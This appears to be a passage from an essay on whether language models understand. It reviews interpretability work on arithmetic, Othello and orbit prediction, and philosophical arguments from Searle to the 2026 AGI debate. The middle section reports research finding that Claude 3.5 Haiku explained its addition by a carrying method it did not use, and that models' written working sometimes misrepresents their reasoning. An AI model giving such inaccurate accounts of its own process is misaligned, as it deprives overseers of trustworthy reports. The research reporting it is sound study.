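The first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because a full turn returns to the same position.

It then gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is too close for safety. A second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees, separates them:

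| Candidate answer | Score, 30° per hour | Score, 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The remaining candidates total zero or less. The lead of the right answer has grown from 0.13 to 1.

The trained network used five circles. Its accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those five from its output, but the network did slightly better when they removed everything else.

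Checks at earlier stages of training showed that the circuit had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums still looked flat. Training penalised large weights, which favoured the circuit because it needs smaller weights than a memorised table of answers. Once the circuit worked, the penalty removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. Without the penalty, the network never switched from memorised answers to the circuit.

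Some networks use more circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that simple networks without attention used about half as many circles as there are numbers, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that the network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 4 by 5 means adding their places in this list, fourth and fifth, which gives 9, or 3 after subtracting a full cycle of six. The third number is 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Multiplication had seemed to need a messier method because earlier analyses found networks using every possible frequency. The paper attributes this to the analysis, since a network can look disorderly when researchers describe it in the wrong terms.

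### Adding August and six

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. One might have expected it to rotate around a circle of twelve instead, since the months repeat and the model does arrange them in a circle when it reads them.

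The researchers tested this by copying part of the model's activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum needed for the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. When the model had named the wrong month, the copied activity still produced the right sum 63% of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore came from the final step of converting the sum back into a month.

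Only 28 units in one layer did most of this addition, and the same units handled months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They also used circles, but in sizes that suit base ten. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8. The circle of two gives 0, so the sum is even. The circle of five gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the circle of ten also gives 4. Larger circles help distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. The researchers had to exaggerate the activity on these circles tenfold to change the model's answers reliably, so the mechanism probably has other parts.

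Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related method in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "near 92". The other found the last digit, using a stored fact that 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

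The model used the stored fact in places that hardly look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the fact helped the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

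When asked how it had found 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation too, and found the same features as before. The model had learned to add by being corrected when its answers were wrong, but it had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method.

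These tracings are selective. The researchers worked with a simplified copy of the model and report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### People's sums and people's explanations

People also have a sense of rough size that is partly separate from exact calculation. In 1991, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer do simple sums exactly but still rejected answers that were far off. People also check the last digit crudely. Krueger and Hallford found in 1984 that people reject a wrong sum faster if it is odd when it should be even. The circle of two represents the same information, whether a number is odd or even. And most adults remember that 6 and 9 make 15, as Claude 3.5 Haiku in effect did.

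The model's method resembles human arithmetic less closely for larger sums. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head usually works in steps, holds a partial result in mind and takes longer if they have to carry a 1. The model runs both paths at the same time and uses the same number of layers for every sum.

People also give false explanations like the model's. In 1998, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave children problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most children began answering too fast to have done the calculation, so they must have noticed that the fives cancel, but they still said they had added and subtracted. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality.

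People explain how they reached an answer more accurately when they consciously attend to the steps, as they do when carrying a 1 on paper. The closest equivalent in a language model is its written working, but Lindsey and colleagues found cases where this misrepresented how the model reached its answer.

### A board the network never saw

Researchers have used the board game Othello to test whether networks keep track of a changing situation, which arithmetic, with its fixed rules, doesn't require. Each move in Othello can flip several of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves alone. It learned to continue games with legal moves, even after an opening they had left out of its training. A quarter of all possible games start with that opening.

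The team then trained classifiers, called probes, to work out the state of each square from the model's activity. Simple probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model instead encoded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Simple probes trained on this distinction identified almost the whole board correctly.

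A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activity. But when the researchers altered that activity to encode a different board, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. This is good evidence that the network had a world model of the game and used it.

Some of the evidence against this comes from the same network. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that the network used a large collection of local rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other units tracked how far the game had progressed and favoured moves that are common near the end. The model also relied less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves, when shortcuts are enough.

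Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for world models in a different way. A network that has learned how a situation works should use that knowledge when it learns a new task from a few examples. Their Othello networks did this poorly. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, which was all it was originally trained to do.

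These findings are compatible, because a network can have a partial model and also use shortcuts. People's models are partial too. Rebecca Lawson found in 2006 that many people, including some cyclists, made basic mistakes about where a bicycle's chain and pedals go.

### Orbits without gravity

The same study's experiment with planets is a harder test, because it asks whether good prediction leads to a general law. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance. They then trained it further, on a small sample of correct answers, to give the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

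m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them.

The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers took its answers for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. The program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

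Part of this test is harsher than it looks, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. A network given only positions therefore has little information about that mass, while the comparison model was given it. But this can't easily explain why three of the five formulas left out distance. Failing to discover gravity is also not in itself a failure to match people, since Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in 1609 and Newton published his law 78 years later. The more telling result is that the network behaved as if each sample had its own law.

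Training on prediction alone did not produce Newton's law of gravity here, but a different design might. Lemos and colleagues (2023) had already recovered the law from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why ordinary transformers fail and emphasises the assumptions that guide what a network learns.

### Same picture, different insides

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that give the same output but represent it differently. Their examples came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones to vary further. A small network generates each image by computing every pixel's colour from its position. The researchers trained other networks of the same structure in the usual way to reproduce some of these images almost exactly.

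In one of the images, a skull, changing a single weight in the bred network could open and close the mouth, and the network represented the skull's symmetry once for both sides. In the trained network, changing a single weight usually distorted several parts at once. The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured, because it represents one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled, because it mixes things that ought to be independent. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it makes them less creative and worse at learning new things.

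The experiment proves that a network can produce a perfect output from a poor representation. It is weak evidence about language models, because each network learned only one picture, and nothing in that task required it to learn how skulls vary. The bred networks had also passed through many earlier images that people found interesting. Training on varied material may have some of the same effect, as it did for the networks that learned clock arithmetic from thousands of sums.

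### Principles beside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz arrange findings like these in three tiers. At the lowest, a network has concepts, such as a feature that unites many descriptions of one bridge. At the next, it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of facts that change, such as the state of an Othello board. At the highest, it has a principle that replaces a list of separate facts, as rotation replaced the memorised sums. (They treat these as three kinds of understanding, which depends on what understanding requires.)

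A model that reaches a higher tier still keeps the simpler methods below it. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, with little central control. Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated some of these mechanisms. When they removed weights that mattered only for a few particular inputs, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

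The mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Some models have a circuit that follows the form of an argument correctly, but associations with the content can override it. Such a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion is that some apples are institutions.

People make this mistake too. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. People do have this ability, but they use it unevenly, and the tracings mostly cover a single pass of the model, before it has written anything it could check. Their remark that language models have trouble finding new principles in ARC puzzles is also dated, given the 2026 scores.

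On present evidence, language models, like people, use general concepts, remembered facts, rough estimates and a few real rules, and give explanations that may not match how they reached an answer. The algorithms they build from these often differ from ours. Adding by rotation, for example, is unlike any method that people are known to use. The comparison is limited because nobody has traced 36 + 59 through a person's neurons, as researchers have through much of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

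## What the differences imply for machine understanding

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a method that few people would recognise as their own. Tracing the method doesn't settle whether the model understands addition, because that also depends on what understanding is. People often argue that a language model doesn't understand because it works differently from a brain, or that it does because it performs as well as a person, without first saying what understanding is.

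The first argument also depends on the premise that understanding requires the brain's process. But people can use different processes for the same task. The physicist Richard Feynman and the statistician John Tukey once compared how they counted seconds in their heads. Feynman could read while counting but couldn't talk, because he was saying the numbers to himself. Tukey could talk but couldn't read, because he was watching the numbers go past on an imaginary tape. Both men understood counting. A defender could reply that both used neurons, but that makes the material the requirement instead of the process, which needs a separate argument.

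The second argument assumes that good performance is enough to show understanding. Suppose a student memorises the answers to last year's physics exam and the teacher sets the same exam again. The student gets full marks, but the teacher would no longer take the marks as a sign of understanding after finding out about the memorising. If good performance is enough, it has to extend to more than one exam.

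### A table of falls and an equation

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target. Specifying both can make such disputes more precise. In the question "Does AI understand language?", the system could be language models in general, one trained model, or a model together with its notes and search tools. The target could be English grammar or what a grieving friend means.

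They then distinguish two basic accounts of understanding. On a model-based account, a system understands something if it has the right internal representations or algorithms. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what the system can do. Either account can also require that the system have certain experiences or a certain causal history, such as having learned about strawberries through some connection with real strawberries.

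Their main example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates

d = ½gt²

where t is the time in seconds and g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it can be less accurate than a real measurement. On one test, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%.

If understanding is just the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On a model-based account, EQUATION does, because it represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP doesn't. But an ability-based account doesn't have to favour LOOK-UP, since abilities that this test didn't measure can also count. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. For a fall on the Moon, the same formula works with g changed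 to 1.6, but the table would need new measurements.

The programs are hard to compare by causal history. LOOK-UP's numbers come from real falls, which connects it to its target, though that target may be only those particular falls. EQUATION's origin is unspecified. The experience requirement doesn't distinguish the programs, since there is no reason to think either experiences anything.

The accounts also disagree about which differences between networks and brains are important:

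| Proposed requirement | Differences that would matter | Differences that would not |
|---|---|---|
| An internal model | Using a different law of gravity for each sample of planets | Spikes or cell types, unless they change what the system represents |
| An ability | Failing with unfamiliar objects, rooms or combinations | Anything inside the system that has no effect on what it can do |
| A causal history | Learning about strawberries only from text | Accuracy, or the design of the units |
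| Experience | Whatever makes brains conscious, which nobody has established | Accuracy |

On all of these accounts, a system's energy use doesn't affect whether it understands. The amount of training data doesn't directly affect it either, though a system that needs a lot of data may have learned something closer to a table of cases than to an equation.

### A man following rules

The best-known argument that performance is not enough for understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle looks up the characters by shape, copies out others as the instructions direct, and passes them back. His answers read like a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer running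 the same program would do, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

The most common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and that he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

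Defenders of the reply think that one head would then contain two sets of knowledge. If someone asks in Chinese where the speaker grew up, the program may produce the characters for Chengdu, while the man writing them grew up in Denver and doesn't know what was asked. His ignorance is little evidence of whether the program understands. This seems right, but it shows only that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the program, not that the program understands.

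The story also makes the work sound much simpler than it is. A Llama 4 model needs about 34 billion arithmetic operations to produce a single token. A person doing one operation per second, without sleep, would need more than 1,000 years to finish them. People's intuitions about a man with a book may be a poor guide to such a process, although Searle could fairly answer that the process is still rule-following, however many rules it involves.

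Searle applied his Chinese room argument to simulated brains too. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that copies, connection by connection, the neurons of a Chinese speaker. He thought nothing there would understand Chinese. People who use the argument against today's networks often overlook this. If Searle is right, giving a network realistic dendrites, spikes and feedback loops would bring it no closer to understanding. Only the brain's physical powers would matter, and he never identified which ones. The argument therefore does not support the idea that networks fail to understand because they learn or represent things differently from brains.

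### Every conversation in advance

Ned Block's 1981 example is a better objection to relying on performance, because it doesn't depend on what a man in a room feels. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and gives the next line. It could pass any test of that length, but it only searches a list, and the intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote that list.

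Nobody could build this machine. If a person had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there would be 10⁹⁰ possible series of remarks after 30 turns, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says that this doesn't matter, because if an unintelligent machine could in principle give all the right answers, then intelligence isn't the same as giving them.

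Maudlin is right about that, but the machine's size matters when we use performance as evidence. Millière and Buckner note that language models write text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models of this kind can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. For the smaller Llama 4 model, that comes to about 49 gigabytes. The text in an average Llama 4 training run takes up about 2,500 times as much. A model that small must answer by some means other than looking up whole conversations.

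A more careful sceptic would say that a language model interpolates, which means it handles new cases only when they are close to cases it has seen. Experiments can test this claim, unlike Block's thought experiment. The small network that learned addition by rotation did more than blend nearby sums, but language models also use many shortcuts. Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

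### Words without things

A child learns the word "dog" with dogs around, but a system that learns only from text seems to be like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each symbol leads only to other symbols, never to the things they refer to. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment to make an argument about language models. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk well, and when she describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can praise the idea. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon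 from some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

As a prediction about behaviour, this has not held up. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, whose answers were useless, but current models give sensible advice. The octopus had learned from only two people's messages, while current models learn from trillions of words, which contain a great deal of information about sticks and bears. Bender and Koller could still say that the advice means something only to the person reading it. Their argument would then be about what meaning is, so better answers from a model couldn't refute it.

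Some philosophers reply that words get their reference from history. Someone who has heard of Napoleon only once can still refer to him, because the name was passed down through other speakers from people who knew him. Millière and Buckner describe Mandelkern and Linzen's proposal that a language model's words could refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. One objection is that a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do, and a model may have no intentions. Even if the reply works, reference is a weak form of understanding, since someone who has heard of Napoleon only once understands almost nothing about him.

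Another reply is that meaning comes from how concepts relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machines exist, and a text can teach how the idea relates to energy and friction. Research with blind people shows how much language can convey. In 2019, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that people born blind judged the similarities between verbs such as "glimmer" and "sparkle" much as sighted people did. But blind people have other senses and a lifetime of dealing with objects, so the finding doesn't show that language alone would be enough.

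Bender and Koller's argument concerns training on text alone, but most leading models now also train on images. Mollo and Millière think the images matter less than later training in which people reward a model for true answers, because this favours internal states that track the world. If so, having a body and learning from pictures both matter less than whether training ever corrects a model for being wrong about the world.

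### Hinton's family trees

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the connectionists who wrote the 1986 chapter on what makes people smarter than machines, thinks that language models do understand. He traces his argument to a tiny network he described that year. The network learned facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as "father", it had to name the related person. The families had 24 people and 12 relationships, which gave 104 facts, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of those facts.

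The network had only six units to encode each person, so it couldn't give everyone a separate unit. It learned to use some of these units for nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the training data didn't label any of them. These features made prediction possible. For example, if someone belongs to the youngest generation and the relationship is "father", the answer must belong to the generation above. The network then completed most of the four remaining facts correctly.

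Hinton argues that large language models do the same on an enormous scale. They turn words into features, and the features interact to predict the next word. In his view this is also the best theory we have of how people understand sentences, so people who call a model "just autocomplete" overlook how much it takes to predict well. In 2023 he described giving GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that the blue rooms needed repainting and the yellow ones didn't.

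A simple goal can produce a complicated system, so knowing what a network's training rewarded is not the same as knowing what the network does. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) supports this with an analogy. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, but it would be silly to dismiss people as "next-child producers".

This is a good defence against the "autocomplete" remark, but it doesn't prove Hinton's positive claim. One puzzle can't show whether GPT-4 reasoned about fading paint or followed a familiar pattern. His claim that people understand in the same way also goes beyond the evidence, because although networks and brains share some representations, many found in networks have no known counterpart in the brain. Hinton doesn't need that claim. On a model-based account, the family network could understand something about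 families because it encoded generations and used them, whether or not any brain does the same.

### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against judging models by exams. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

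"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models had to define each concept, judge whether something was an example of it, produce an example, and edit one. Their definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its "potemkin rate", an error rate scaled so that 1 means chance performance, was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

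The figure of 0.55 is twice the models' error rate, which was about 27.5% of the judgements. The researchers doubled the rate so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. The other two figures are ordinary error rates of 40%.

In another test, the models produced examples and non-examples of a concept, then judged their own work in a separate conversation. They contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, but the rate ranged from about 32% for GPT-4o to less than 2% for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

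People can also define a concept and then misapply it, so the study would be stronger if people had taken the same tests. Instead, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. This is convincing when a model fails to rhyme, but less so when it misjudges whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not describe the leading models of late 2026.

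The study's explanation of why exams can mislead doesn't depend on those rates. An exam includes only a few of the thousands of possible questions. This works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Suppose everyone who gets haiku wrong either thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, or thinks any three lines will do. Asking whether a poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku is then enough to test someone's understanding, because only people who know the rule will say no.

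Suppose a machine checks only the first two lines. It also rejects that poem, because the second line is too long, so it passes the test. But it would accept a poem with 5, 7 and 9 syllables. People don't make this mistake, so the examiner had no reason to test for it, and a question that works well for people doesn't reveal the machine's error.

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a similar case with BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT did nearly as well as people on a test that involved choosing the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that such words no longer helped, BERT did little better than guessing.

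Tests designed for people can also make a machine look worse than it is. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are designed for players who remember their own reasoning, and models scored far higher with software that preserved theirs. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has complained that researchers also treat machines unfairly by comparing them with an ideal person who never makes mistakes. A fair test would look for the ways each system is likely to fail and compare the machine's scores with those of real people.

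### Has AI reached human-level intelligence?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. The lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, is not the Chen who co-wrote *Machine understanding*. Their claim is about intelligence rather than understanding, but it relies on the same inference from performance to mind.

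They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike mind. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which hardly any people achieve. They judged that the leading models had already reached the first two. In one Turing test, for example, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.

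Much of the essay answers objections by asking whether we would apply the same standard to people. It compares models' fabrications to people's false memories, and models' lack of bodies to Stephen Hawking's paralysis, which didn't make him less intelligent. It also compares models, which act only when someone asks them to, to the Oracle of Delphi, who did the same. Chen, Belkin and colleagues add that when we judge other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding".

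That last comparison is the weakest part of the argument. We don't look inside other people's heads because we usually can't, and because we already know that their brains are like ours. Maudlin gives the example of an apple in a grocer's shop. A quick look is enough to identify it, unless you know that someone has been stocking the shelves with good imitations. The origin of an answer is legitimate evidence about what produced it. With networks we can also examine the process directly, and it would be odd to ignore the results because we usually can't do the same with people.

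In *AI and the human mind*, a published reply to the essay, Vannacci (2026) takes this asymmetry too far. He argues that engineers built language models to predict tokens, and that this known mechanism explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. But knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it got 95 from 36 and 59, and researchers had to trace the computation to find out. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, the same reasoning would imply that people aren't intelligent. He could exempt people because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then his standard would apply only to machines.

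Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that developers train models to produce the signs that the essay takes as evidence of thought. He says a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, which is different from knowing it. This is a serious problem for the Turing test, because developers can train a model directly to sound human. It is less serious when the test is whether a program runs or a proof is correct. Salvaggio accepts that the difference between knowing and behaving as if one knows matters little for code.

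Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also wrote a reply, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that artificial general intelligence originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on well-known tests don't establish it. They describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but they didn't show that people tended to hold back when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident answers.

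Part of their case is out of date. They played down AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated and sometimes obscure problems, which was reasonable at the start of 2026 but not after the proofs of that autumn. AI now arguably reaches the essay's third level, at least in mathematics. Their point about flexibility has held up better outside mathematics, because robots still do badly in many ordinary situations.

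Some of the disagreement comes from the word "general". Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, pointed out that the essay bases its definition on almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet calls expecting control of a body a human-centred bias. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, describes human-level intelligence as a loose collection of related abilities, so a machine can have it in one sense and not in another. This fits the evidence better than a plain yes or no, because a system that can prove a major theorem but can't reliably press a button three times is above the human level in one respect and below it in another.

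### Is experience necessary?

Some people think a machine can't understand anything unless it is conscious. This is plausible for some things, such as feelings. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that her daughter hasn't felt it, even if she knows the word. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle, which a model can write about but has never felt.

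The claim that understanding requires experience is much less plausible for gravity or the rules of Othello than for love. People often feel that they understand something when they don't, as many find out when they try to draw a bicycle. Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest that even with love, experience may be how people come to understand it rather than part of the understanding. If so, a system that got the same internal model some other way could understand love without having felt it.

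If understanding requires experience, we need to find out which physical differences affect experience. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, separate two versions of the claim that only living things can be conscious. The first says that biology matters even if a machine processes information in exactly the same way. They argue that no experiment could support this version. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip that did the same job, the patient would behave as before and report the same experiences, so no measurement could show whether consciousness had gone.

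The other version is that living tissue can process information in ways that machines can't. Researchers can test this if someone names such a process and shows that consciousness depends on it. The way dendrites combine signals is one candidate, since experiments have linked it to consciousness. But no one has shown that a machine couldn't combine signals in the same way. Until someone does, the differences between dendrites and units justify further research but not the conclusion that networks can't understand.

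### More than one kind of understanding

In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that both sides may be asking too simple a question, because there could be several kinds of understanding.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as relying on compact models of causes. Astronomers once predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles, then Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with one law. People seem to want explanations like this even when a more complicated method predicts just as well. Language models, by contrast, may succeed by using vast numbers of statistical relations. Mitchell and Krakauer think this could count as a different kind of understanding. They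 compare it with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately without giving biologists a simple theory of how proteins fold.

They expected each kind to suit different problems. Statistical systems would do best where much knowledge has been recorded, and people where there is little knowledge but the causes are clear. The second half of this forecast has not held up well. The ARC-AGI-3 games give players very little information, yet leading models were solving most of them within months.

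The two kinds of understanding are also less distinct than they looked in 2023. The network that learned clock arithmetic replaced memorised sums with a general method, which is a small version of the step from a list of observations to a law. People also rely on memorised facts and shallow associations much of the time. A single system can therefore understand one thing through a compact model and another through many correlations.

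Allowing several kinds of understanding risks making the word exclude nothing, since LOOK-UP could then have a kind too. One safeguard is to say what each kind lets a system do. LOOK-UP can only repeat its measurements. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has examined, though it is less reliable at predicting how a single mutation will change that shape. A biologist who knows why a particular bond holds the protein together may be able to predict the mutation's effect but not the shape of another protein.
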